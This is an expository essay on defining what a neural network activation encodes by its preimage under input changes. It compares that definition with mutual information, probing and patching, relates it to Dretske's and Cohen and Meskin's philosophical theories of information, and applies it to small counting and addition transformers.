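# Defining what a model represents by which input changes alter its activations

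## What it means to define information by sensitivity

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output from an input in many small steps. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next; an image classifier takes in pixels and computes a score for each category. These steps produce thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Training, the automatic adjustment of the network's parameters over many examples, determines what these numbers represent, rather than a programmer, and it produces no record of what each one means. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to work this out after training.

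A researcher first picks an activation site, a place in the network such as the output of a layer or of an attention head (the component that moves information between positions in a text in a transformer, the design behind most language models). The activation is the vector of numbers the network computes there for a given input. With the trained parameters held fixed, the activation depends only on the input, so z = f(x), where x is the input, z is the activation, and f is all the computation between them. The question is what information z, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, carries about x.

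One way to define what an activation z represents is by which changes to the input would alter z and which would leave it nearly the same. Suppose z encodes only that the subject of a sentence is John. Then "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" should give almost the same activation, and a sentence about Mary should give a different one. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar et al., 2024) gives this example and defines the idea formally. Related ideas appeared earlier in philosophy.

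### The preimage of an activation

Take an input whose activation needs interpreting, the query input, and let z be its activation. The preimage of z is the set

B = {x in X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

or, in words, all the allowed inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of z.

X is the input space, the set of inputs the analysis considers. It might contain all English sentences, the images in one dataset, or every sum of two three-digit numbers. An input outside X cannot be in B, even if its activation is similar.

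D measures how far apart two activations are. Common choices are the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the same distance divided by the length of z, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two vectors. The choice can matter because all three treat every dimension of the activation alike, and Huang and colleagues concede that a network's own geometry may be less uniform.

The threshold ε is the distance up to which two activations count as the same. With ε = 0 the result is the exact preimage, which is seldom useful because two different inputs to a realistic network rarely produce exactly the same activation, so the exact preimage often contains only the query input. The argument for a positive threshold is that later parts of the network can detect a large change in the activation more easily than a very small one. It is harder to decide how large the threshold should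 be. Huang and colleagues vary ε and settle on a value at which they can read a coherent concept off the preimage, so the measurement depends partly on human judgment of what is coherent.

To infer what the activation represents from B, researchers usually look through the inputs in B and note what they have in common. One way to formalize this is to say that, relative to X, D and ε, the activation encodes a property P when every input in B has P and at least one input in X lacks it. The second condition excludes properties that every input in X shares. For example, if X contains only English sentences, every member of B is in English regardless of the activation.

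Equivalently, the clause about B requires every allowed input without P to have an activation more than ε away from z. This is a condition on sensitivity, meaning how far the activation moves when the input changes in a given way. The activation encodes nothing if B is all of X, and it encodes everything that distinguishes the query from any other allowed input if B contains only the query. Since the query always belongs to its own preimage, an activation can only encode what is true of the query.

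### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of three features, c, s and n, each either 0 or 1, and the activation is a single number, z = c + 0.05s + n. The activation depends strongly on c and n and only weakly on s. The query input has c = 1, s = 1 and n = 0, so its activation is 1.05. The distance between two activations is their absolute difference, and ε is 0.1.

| c | s | n | Activation | Distance from 1.05 |
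|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.00 |

Suppose first that X contains only two inputs, (0,0,0) and (1,1,0), with the features in the order c, s, n. The preimage contains only the query, so the activation seems to encode both c = 1 and s = 1. This result doesn't depend on the tiny weight on s. Because c and s always have the same value in X, an activation that encodes c also appears to encode s.

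Now let X contain all four combinations of c and s, with n still at 0. The input (1,0,0) has activation 1.00, well within the threshold, so it joins the preimage. The inputs in the preimage now differ in s but share the same c, so the activation encodes only c.

When X contains all eight inputs, (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) also join B. The inputs in B no longer all have the same value of c, or the same value of n. In each of them, exactly one of c and n equals 1, so the activation encodes only this fact and weaker statements that follow from it, such as "c and n are not both 1". The function and the number 1.05 have stayed the same throughout.

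Lowering ε to 0.01 in the four-input space leaves only the query in B, so the activation encodes s again. With the same threshold over all eight inputs, B contains (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). The activation then encodes s but still does not encode c, which may look odd because the effect of s is twenty times weaker than that of c.

The verdict "exactly one of c and n" has a counterpart in neuroscience. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine a face-selective brain area that responds identically to a real face and to an electric outlet that looks like one. On a purely informational account, the area represents "a face or something face-like", so its response to the outlet is not a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a further assumption, such as that the area's function is to find other people. The preimage definition also leaves no room for mistakes, since whatever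 an activation encodes is true of the query. Researchers disagree about whether this counts against the definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that Harding (2023) requires that an activation could in principle misrepresent a property, but the 2025 paper itself drops this requirement.

### Changing the threshold and changing the inputs

Raising ε with X fixed can only enlarge B, because any input within the smaller distance is also within the larger one. The inputs in a larger set share no more properties than those in the smaller set it contains, so raising ε can only remove properties from what the activation encodes.

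Enlarging X can remove a property P from what the activation encodes, or add one. P is removed if a new input lacks P and its activation lies within ε of z, because that input joins the preimage. P can be added if every allowed input had P until then and the new input, which lacks it, has an activation farther from z. In the four-input space, the activation does not encode n = 0, since every allowed input has that property. Adding (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), whose activations of 2.00 and 2.05 are far from the query's, makes the activation encode n = 0 along with c = 1. After the last two inputs are added, it encodes neither.

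The threshold affects how much detail an activation is said to encode. Huang and colleagues took an activation from a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers, on the input 550 + 737. At the finest threshold, it encodes that the first number begins with 5 and the second with 7. At a somewhat higher threshold, it encodes the 5 and the 7 but not their order, and at a still higher one, only that one of the numbers begins with 5. They find this reassuring because the descriptions differ in detail without contradicting one another. But with X fixed, the preimage at a lower threshold always lies inside the preimage at a higher one, so the descriptions had to be consistent, and their consistency is not a finding about the network.

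A threshold can also be too fine to be useful. In the same model, the activation at the plus sign seemed at first to encode the first two digits of the first number. But the largest distance between any two activations at that site, over all inputs, was 0.0184. At that threshold or any larger one, the preimage is the entire input space and the activation encodes nothing. Huang and colleagues then replaced the activation with its average and found that the model's output barely changed. This test, which is not part of the definition, is good evidence that the coarser threshold gave the right answer.

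A researcher who chooses the wrong ε gets a description that is too fine or too coarse, while one who chooses the wrong X may name the wrong feature, as happened with s in the two-input space.

### Other definitions of what an activation encodes

Sensitivity has three main alternatives, which roughly match the categories Baker and colleagues use to sort how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. An internal state may carry information, carry it in a form that something could use, or carry information that the system does use. On their account, the three serve different research projects, and none is more correct than the others.

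Mutual information belongs to the least demanding level. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(P; Z) = H(P) − H(P | Z), where the entropy H(P) is the uncertainty about P, in bits, and H(P | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. It requires a set of inputs and a probability for each, but it doesn't depend on how far the activation moves. If the four inputs with n = 0 are equally likely, the activation in the worked example carries one bit about c and one bit about s, because its exact value determines both. If all eight inputs are equally likely, it still carries one bit about s but only half a bit about c, because the values 1.00 and 1.05, which together occur half the time, don't determine c.

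This indifference to distance causes problems in real networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that in a deterministic network with strictly monotone nonlinearities, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs and a constant independent of the network's parameters for discrete ones. Different inputs produce different activations, however close together, so no information is lost. Similarly, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, so by this measure the network's processing adds nothing.

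Researchers often round activations before estimating mutual information. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) divided each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1 and computed mutual information over 4,096 equally likely inputs. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), such estimates can track how activations cluster in space instead of any real loss of information. That criticism is fair if the goal was to measure mutual information. Rounding also reintroduces a distance and a threshold. With intervals of width 0.1 in the four-input example, 1.00 and 1.05 fall in the same interval, as do 0 and 0.05, so the information about s drops from one bit to none.

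Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2017). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that they trained linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers to see how well each layer supported the task. If the probe predicts well on fresh examples, the property is decodable. The result depends on which classifiers are allowed. In the four-input example, a linear probe on z amounts to one cut-off point, and a cut-off at 0.5 gets c right every time. No single cut-off gets s right on more than three of the four inputs, though a more flexible classifier would get all four. So a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) accounts for this by measuring only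 the information that a chosen family of predictors can use.

A probe can also find a property that the preimage does not reveal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, c and 0.05s. A linear probe can recover s perfectly by ignoring the first coordinate and multiplying the second by 20, but under Euclidean distance with ε = 0.1, the preimage still includes inputs with both s = 0 and s = 1. Probing also requires choosing a property in advance, and a probe's score is an average over many activations, whereas a preimage describes one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which word has which label, and that researchers therefore introduced control tasks with random labels to see how much of a probe's success comes from memorisation.

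The most demanding rival definition looks at how later computation uses the activation. Its standard tool is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input and measures the effect on the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. If the answer doesn't change, *PatchLens* concludes that the information was elsewhere, but a network may carry the same information along two routes, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among the risks of the method.

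In experiments, how well a probe decodes information from activations does not always match how much those activations influence the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count, but probes could only weakly decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well from activations at those positions, but these activations had no influence on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model, using a probe for true and false statements. The internal features closest to the probe's direction were poor candidates for driving the model's behaviour. Features selected by how active they were as well as by their closeness to that direction flipped the behaviour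 nearly three times as often.

The preimage definition doesn't measure whether the network uses the information, because f stops at the activation site. Deleting the rest of the network would not change B. The definition assumes that later layers are likely to respond to large changes in the activation, and this assumption can be wrong. A later layer that computed only the digits of z after the decimal point would respond to s and ignore c, whatever the preimage at ε = 0.1 contained.

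Patching, like the preimage, depends on which inputs are compared. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the second prompt "essentially defines the task". If we patch the activation from (1,1,0) into a run on (0,0,0), any change in the output could come from c or from s. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore limits the conclusion from a successful patch to "the tested distribution".

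### Which inputs to allow

Each of these definitions needs a set of inputs, X, which most published claims about activations leave implicit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this choice part of the question, so that an interpretability task is fully specified only with a distribution of queries, a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. This still leaves open which inputs to choose, and there are at least five candidates for X.

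The training data is the obvious source of inputs to test. The network was fitted to those inputs, a sample is easy to draw, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) treats such a sample as a natural stand-in for the true distribution. But features in natural data are correlated, which makes it hard to tell which one a response depends on. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red. A response to colour would then be mistaken for a response to ripeness. Using a variety that can be both ripe and green would separate the two. Similarly, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if topic and tone always change together in text data,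 what a method recovers will not correspond to either one separately.

For anyone who has to rely on the network, it is better to define sensitivity over the inputs the network meets in use, which may differ a good deal from the training data. For example, people write prompts to get round a model's refusals, and Joshi and colleagues warn that if an intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, that doesn't justify expecting the same effect on new prompts of this kind. However, future inputs aren't available when the network is tested.

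A third option is to build X from the templates of a single task. A template is a fixed sentence with slots, such as "The ... is in", which the researcher fills with different landmarks. This lets the researcher vary c and s independently, which natural data does not allow. However, the test cannot identify anything the template holds constant as a separate property, as with n in the four-input space. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, argues that explanations checked only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding, and that a real mechanism should still predict behaviour when the researcher deliberately breaks the shortcuts.

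Alternatively, the researcher can allow only changes that a human finds meaningful, such as another name in the sentence, another object in the picture, or the same face in different light. The results will then almost inevitably be in terms that people care about. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, a network may track something for which people have no word, and comparisons restricted to familiar changes would miss it.

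Finally, X can contain every possible input, such as every string of characters or every grid of pixels. For all but the smallest models, there are too many to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish that the network was not trained to handle sensibly. Because the definition requires P to hold for every member of B, however unlikely, one meaningless string that lands within ε of z and lacks P is enough to rule the property out. But a conclusion about all possible inputs, unlike one based on the other choices of X, cannot be overturned by a further input.

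## A counterfactual theory of information in philosophy

Philosophers had to choose which possibilities to compare long before anyone looked for preimages in neural networks. They wanted to explain how one event, such as a doorbell ringing, can carry information about another, such as a visitor arriving, and hoped to use the answer to explain knowledge and belief. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explained this relation in terms of probability. In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed using counterfactuals instead, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Their theory is closer than Dretske's to a definition by sensitivity.

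### Dretske's definition

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how much information passes from a source to a receiver on average. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, objects that an average cannot tell us what any single message is about. His own definition therefore applies to individual signals. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

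P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability of there being some is 1. The other condition excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived.

The preimage definition has the same structure. Suppose the signal is that an activation lies within ε of z, and every input in X has positive probability. Then the probability of a property P given the signal is 1 if every input in the preimage has P, and its probability before the signal is below 1 if some input in X lacks P. X corresponds to the possibilities that k leaves open.

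Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make "s is F" and "s is G" each 0.91 probable while "s is F and G" fell below 0.9, so it would carry both pieces of information but not their conjunction. A lower threshold would also break what he calls the xerox principle, that if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C, because two links of 0.91 can make a chain of about 0.83. Finally, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that this person has the information that it is.

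According to Dretske, a signal doesn't carry information about something it correlates with perfectly if the correlation is accidental. A thermometer reading 72°F carries information about the room it is in, but not about another room that happens to be at 72°F, because the reading doesn't depend on the other room's temperature. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a neural state can carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. The preimage definition would assign both properties to the state if X contained plastic spheres and wooden cubes but no wooden spheres. Dretske can separate them because he considers how the state would respond to a wooden sphere, even if there are none. But where a law connects two properties, as with being water and containing oxygen, he accepts that no signal can carry the information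 that something has the first without carrying the information that it has the second.

### Setting possibilities aside

Real signals seem unable to meet this standard, because the spring in a voltmeter might weaken or break, or a prankster might have tampered with the meter. Dretske answers that every calculation of information treats some conditions as fixed. He calls these channel conditions. The ways they might have varied are irrelevant alternatives, and he sets their probability at 0. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air.

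His example of the twins shows that the information a signal carries depends on which possibilities are relevant. Someone sees Jimmy come through the door, but Jimmy has an identical twin, Johnny. If it might have been Johnny, the light reaching the observer's eye doesn't carry the information that Jimmy is home, even if Johnny rarely comes back so early. It carries only the information that one of the two is. But if Johnny has moved abroad, so that his arrival is no longer a relevant possibility, the same light reaching the same observer carries the information that Jimmy is home.

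Dretske concedes that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" in deciding what to treat as fixed, and argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature. His later *Epistemology and Information* works through a case in which the choice is far from obvious. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo naming the person selected. Because Barbara is in poor health, they have agreed to write "Herman" if the lot falls on her. The memo "Herman" therefore leaves two equally likely candidates. Averaged over all eight outcomes, the memos transmit 2.75 of the 3 bits needed to identify one person in eight.

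Suppose that Nancy is selected and the memo names her. No other outcome would have produced that memo, so by Dretske's 1981 definition it carries the information that Nancy was selected. Others object that an employer who trusts every memo is relying on a channel that is sometimes misleading, so being right this time doesn't give him knowledge. They disagree about whether to count only the signals that would make him believe that Nancy was selected, or all the signals that would give him a belief about who was selected. In this later paper, Dretske takes no side. He calls the matter a "choice point" and describes communication theory as a tool for expressing solutions reached by other means. This is a large concession, since much of the appeal of an information-based theory of knowledge was that it might supply those solutions. The preimage definition follows the 1981 view, because it interprets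 each activation separately, whether or not other activations are ambiguous.

### Cohen and Meskin's replacement

On Cohen and Meskin's theory, x's being F carries information about y's being G if and only if it is non-vacuously true that x would not have been F had y not been G. The Informational Turn's *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* reproduces this definition and adds that both events must have actually happened. *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) explains the theory with the example of smoke, which carries information about a fire if there would have been no smoke without the fire.

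The word "non-vacuously" rules out information about necessary truths. On the usual logic, a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true, so without the restriction everything would carry the information that 2 + 2 = 4. Dretske's requirement that P(s is F | k) be below 1 and the requirement that X contain an input without the property also rule out such information.

Cohen and Meskin had two main reasons for preferring counterfactuals. First, Dretske's definition needs the probability of the source given the signal, and it is unclear what that probability is. If it is a propensity, for instance, fire may have a tendency to produce smoke, but it makes little sense to say that smoke has a tendency to have been produced by fire. Second, they wanted information to be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on what anyone believes or knows. Dretske uses information to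 explain knowledge, yet his definition of information includes a body of knowledge, k. He replied that applying the definition repeatedly can eliminate k, since the receiver must have got that knowledge from earlier signals. Scarantino writes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled out how this would work.

The counterfactual definition mentions neither k nor probabilities, but it still needs a way to decide which alternatives matter. The standard method, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. "If there were no fire, there would be no smoke" is true if there is no smoke in the fireless worlds most similar to ours. Fireless worlds in which a smoke machine produces the same smoke are usually too different from ours to count. But if a film crew is standing by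 with a smoke machine in case the fire fails to start, those worlds may be the most similar, and then the smoke carries no information about fire.

The ordering of worlds therefore plays the role of an input space. But the preimage definition requires checking every input in X that lacks P, while the counterfactual definition requires checking only the nearest ones, and which these are depends on P. The counterfactual definition can therefore give a more specific answer over the same X. In the worked example over all eight inputs, the preimage supports only "exactly one of c and n", but under the counterfactual definition the activation encodes c = 1, provided that the nearest inputs are those with the fewest features changed.

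This advantage depends on how well we can order alternatives by similarity. It is easy to count changes among three binary features, but there is no equally obvious measure of how much two sentences or two photographs differ. Lewis held that the importance of different kinds of similarity varies with context and interest. Cohen and Meskin accept that our judgments about counterfactuals vary in this way, but maintain that which counterfactuals are true can still be independent of anyone's beliefs. Hájek is more sceptical in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, where he thinks there are structural problems both with "similar" and with the idea of the "most" similar worlds. If he is right, the theory cannot use the ordering to settle which alternatives to compare.

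### Conjunctions and copies

Hilmi Demir (2008) denied that the counterfactual theory had any advantage over Dretske's, rejecting the claims that it explained the flow of information better, made fewer ontological commitments and was more objective. He also argued that it violates a basic requirement called the conjunction principle: if a signal carries the information that B and the information that C, it also carries the information that B and C. That would be a serious problem for the theory, because Dretske required a probability of 1 partly to satisfy this principle.

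Cohen and Meskin replied later the same year with a proof that the principle holds on the standard account of counterfactuals. Suppose the signal would have been absent if B had been false, and also if C had been false. In the nearest world where "B and C" is false, B or C is false. If B is false, that world is also one of the nearest worlds where B is false, because any closer one would also make "B and C" false. The signal is therefore absent in that world. The same reasoning applies if C is false.

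The proof is valid, but it treats "if B and C were not both true" as equivalent to "if B were false or C were false". People seem to interpret these differently. Suppose a light has two switches, both up, and is on only when they are in the same position. If the left switch were down, the light would be off, and likewise for the right. But if the switches were not both up, it seems the light might still be on, because they might both be down. Lassiter credits Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion with showing that disjunctions and negated conjunctions behave differently in the "if" clause of a counterfactual, and that this is an empirical problem for theories based on similarity. Demir's objection therefore fails against the theory as Cohen and Meskin state it, but may succeed against one that follows ordinary judgments.

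According to The Informational Turn, the definition also conflicts with some fairly straightforward properties of information flow. It does conflict with at least the xerox principle, which says that carrying information is transitive. Suppose a lamp is on, and a remote indicator shows whether it is on but freezes in its last position if the power fails. Someone is far more likely to switch the lamp off than the power is to fail, so in the nearest world where the lamp is off, the indicator shows "off". The indicator therefore carries the information that the lamp is on. The lamp's being on carries the information that there is power, because without power it would be off. But without power the indicator would still show "on", so it doesn't carry the information that there is power. Transitivity fails because the nearest world where the lamp is off is not the nearest world without power. Under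 Dretske's definition, this can't happen as long as the set of relevant possibilities stays fixed. If that set includes a power failure, the indicator doesn't carry the information that the lamp is on either.

Cohen and Meskin could reply that this is how information behaves, and the indicator is indeed a poor guide to power failures. But someone who learns from the "on" signal that the lamp is lit can infer that there is power. The theory then has to explain why that person can infer something the signal didn't carry.

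The dispute about objectivity is harder to settle. The simplest way to make Dretske's theory objective is to remove k. Cohen and Meskin answered that this works only if the probabilities are also independent of anyone's beliefs. That seems fair, but their own theory is likewise objective only if the ordering of possible worlds is.

### The shell game

Andrea Scarantino's objection, also from 2008, uses a case of Dretske's in which a peanut lies under one of four shells. Two people know only this. One of them turns over shells 1 and 2, finds nothing, and puts them back. The other doesn't know the result. They then turn over shell 3 together, and it is also empty. The peanut is under shell 4.

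For Dretske, the empty shell 3 carries different information to each of them. The person who has already looked under shells 1 and 2 learns that the peanut is under shell 4, because the probability that it is there becomes 1. The newcomer doesn't receive that information, since shells 1, 2 and 4 all remain possible, each with a probability of one third if the peanut was placed at random.

The counterfactual theory does not refer to what either person knows, so it treats them the same. The relevant statement is "if the peanut were not under shell 4, shell 3 would not have been empty". This is true only if the peanut would then have been under shell 3. But it could just as well have been under shell 1 or 2, with shell 3 still empty, and nothing in the story makes those possibilities more remote. Scarantino concludes that the theory excludes a genuine case of information transmission, since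 the first person learned where the peanut was by looking under shell 3.

In 2006, Cohen and Meskin had described the same case differently. They held that both people receive the information that the peanut is under shell 4, but that only the first comes to know it, because she also has information from her earlier observations. Scarantino complains that they never say what would make the counterfactual true. On the natural ordering it is false, so their verdict is wrong.

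The definition still works here if we count all three observations as the signal. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, shells 1, 2 and 3 would not all have been empty. This counterfactual is true and doesn't refer to the first person's beliefs, and only she has seen under all three shells. But the theory then can't account for what looking under shell 3 added to the information she already had. Dretske can, because on his account her earlier observations reduce the possibilities from four to two. His version is more useful for explaining how someone learns from a sequence of signals, but the case gives no reason to think that information itself depends on what people know.

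### Knowledge and relevant alternatives

Robert Nozick's 1981 condition on knowledge has the same form as Cohen and Meskin's definition, with a belief in place of the signal. A belief that p is sensitive if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had p been false. The relevant-alternatives view instead requires the person's evidence to exclude every relevant alternative, even those that aren't the nearest. The two views can differ about the twins. If Jimmy weren't home, probably nobody would have come through the door at that hour, and the observer would not have believed that he was home. The belief is therefore sensitive, but on Dretske's view it isn't knowledge while Johnny remains a relevant possibility. The views agree more closely about sceptical hypotheses. In Dretske's example, Herman watches a football game, and there is a remote possibility that he is hallucinating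 it. His belief that there is a game can be sensitive, but his belief that he isn't hallucinating is not, since he would still hold it if he were. Dretske sets the possibility of hallucination aside, which gives its absence a probability of 1, so no signal can carry the information that Herman isn't hallucinating.

### The disjunction problem

In the memo case, the name "Herman" carries the information that Herman or Barbara was selected. This is a problem for a theory of thought, though not for a memo. Suppose a state in someone's brain usually occurs when they see a horse, but also occurs when they see a cow in a dark field. If the cow is among the relevant possibilities, the state carries only the information that there is a horse or a cow in the dark. The response to the cow is then not a mistake, although most of us would say that the person mistook the cow for a horse. The same problem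 arises for the brain area that responds to both faces and face-like outlets. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection, the disjunction problem, against theories like Dretske's.

Even if we treat the cow as an irrelevant possibility, the state cannot carry the information that there is a horse on the night when a cow is there instead, because on Dretske's theory a signal can carry only true information. Dretske therefore distinguishes the information a state carries on a given occasion from the kind of information it was developed to carry. Blue ink on a map means water even where the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place, because its role is to carry information about water. Similarly, a child who learns the concept of a bird from examples and corrections acquires an internal state whose role is to carry information about birds. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the state misrepresents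 the airplane.

Dretske may not be entitled to say this. He asks why a child who learns the word "water" from examples that all contain oxygen has not learned a word for things that contain oxygen. He answers that we can test the child on rust or air, which also contain oxygen, and find that the child does not call them water. But in the bird example, the child does call an airplane a bird, so by the same reasoning the child's concept should be "bird or airplane". To call this a mistake, Dretske has to count the response to a new example as evidence of what the concept is in the water case but not in the bird case. He allows that a child's early concepts may be only approximate, which weakens the objection but doesn't explain when an unexpected response shows an error and when it shows a broader concept.

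On Fodor's own solution, the state is about horses because cows in the dark produce it only because horses do. If horses stopped producing it, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still produce it. This gives the intuitive answer without mentioning training, but it relies on counterfactuals about broken causal connections, which are no easier to assess than those about smoke and fire.

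Cohen and Meskin's theory avoids the disjunction only when the lookalike is remote. If the nearest worlds without a horse contain nothing that resembles one, the state carries the information that there is a horse. But they allow that if an angel might have moved a thermometer to its reading of 70°F, the thermometer might carry the disjunctive information that either the room is at 70°F or an angel moved the thermometer. Their definition also applies only to events that have happened, so, like Dretske's, it does not explain the case where a cow is actually in the field.

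Scarantino and Piccinini give up the requirement of certainty. A doorbell makes it likely that there is a visitor, although children sometimes ring and run away. On their view, the ring carries information about a visitor because a visitor is more likely given the ring than without it, even on an occasion when nobody is there. Dretske treats a demon pressing the button as an irrelevant alternative. Even granting him that, Scarantino replies, such children are common enough to make the ring ambiguous. He measures the support that a signal gives to a state of affairs by

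log₂ [ P(state | signal, background data) / P(state | background data) ]

and includes the final probability of each state in the signal's content. A plain disjunction, such as "a visitor or a child playing a prank", follows from this content but omits how likely each alternative is.

These probabilities describe the doorbell well, but the measure of support does not favour the visitor over the prank. Suppose that in any given minute the probability of a visitor is 0.0095 and that of a prank is 0.0005, that both always produce a ring, and that nothing else does. After a ring, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Each is 100 times what it was before, so the ring supports both equally, by about 6.6 bits. The visitor is more probable after the ring only because visitors are more common than pranks. If pranks were more common, the same ring would make a prank the more likely explanation.

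## Counting characters and adding numbers in small transformers

Huang and colleagues, who stated the preimage definition for language models, applied it to two small transformers, one that counts letters and one that adds three-digit numbers. The addition model has exactly 810,000 possible inputs, so a computer can run through all of them. When there are too many inputs to list, their method, InversionView, finds members of a preimage. They also used it on GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text, for which it is harder to decide which inputs to allow.

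### How InversionView samples a preimage

The researchers run the network on many inputs and store each activation with its input and activation site. They then train a second network, the decoder, to reproduce the input from the activation, one character at a time. For the two small networks, the decoder is a two-layer transformer trained on 100 million stored examples. It also receives a label for the activation site, so one decoder can serve every site.

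To interpret a query activation, Huang and colleagues feed it to the decoder, which generates inputs. These samples tend to cluster too closely around the original input because the decoder is trained to reconstruct it. To spread them out, Huang and colleagues raise the temperature, which gives less likely characters a better chance, and add random noise to the activation before decoding. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that trains the generator to produce text with a similar activation rather than to reconstruct the original input.

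Each sample goes through the original network, and it belongs to the preimage if its activation is within ε of the query's. A string has a separate activation at each character, and in most cases it counts if any one of them is within ε. A person then compares samples inside and outside the preimage, looking for what only those inside have in common.

For both small networks, D is the Euclidean distance between two activations divided by the length of the query activation, and ε is 0.1. An activation therefore counts as the same as the query's if the distance between them is at most a tenth of the query activation's length.

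### Correct samples and missing ones

A bad decoder can miss members of the preimage, but it cannot add false ones, because the original network determines every distance. If the decoder never generates some group of inputs that lie within ε, the samples have more in common than the full preimage does, so the activation seems to encode more than it does. Leaving those inputs out of X would have the same effect.

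Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages such gaps, because a decoder that gives a group of inputs very low probability will have a high loss on those inputs. This guarantee is weak for rare inputs, since training minimises the average loss and a rare group contributes little to it.

They also tested for gaps directly on the addition network. For each of eight randomly chosen query activations, they computed the decoder's probability of generating each of the 810,000 inputs and plotted it against the input's distance from the query. No input close to a query had a disproportionately low probability. At the normal temperature and without noise, the decoder was unlikely to generate some inputs near the edge of the preimage, but doubling the temperature or adding noise made them much more likely.

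This is good evidence that the decoder works for those eight activations. But the test was possible only because the input space is small enough to list, and in that case the decoder isn't needed. The counting network has too many inputs to list, since three letters that occur nine times each can appear in about 228 billion orders. A more general check is to write counterexamples, inputs that lack the property an activation seems to encode, and see whether they fall outside the preimage. They always did, although this only tests alternatives that somebody has thought of.

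Huang and Hahn, two of the same researchers, later replaced the decoder with a search in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025). They stored about a million activations and searched them for those most similar to the query. This removes the risk that a decoder overlooks something, but the preimage can then contain only inputs whose activations were stored.

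### Counting a letter

A typical input to the counting network is "gagbbag|g:", and the correct continuation is 3, because the target letter, which follows the bar, occurs three times before the bar. Every string has three different letters before the bar, each occurring between one and nine times. The network has two layers with one attention head each, and its activations consist of 64 numbers. Huang and colleagues trained it on three quarters of a set of 1.56 million strings, and it gave the right count for 99.53% of the rest.

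In each layer, the attention head moves information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the result at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream.

In the first layer, the head at the target letter attends to earlier occurrences of the same letter. In one query string, the target is g and occurs three times. Before the MLP, all strings with activations within 0.1 of the query's have g as their target, but some contain three g's and others four. Two of the strings with four are closer to the query than one of those with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's are within 0.1.

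Another example uses a string with seven a's. Before the MLP, some strings with eight a's are only 0.065 away from it. After the MLP, all the samples with seven a's are within 0.016 of it, and the nearest sample with any other number of a's is 0.158 away.

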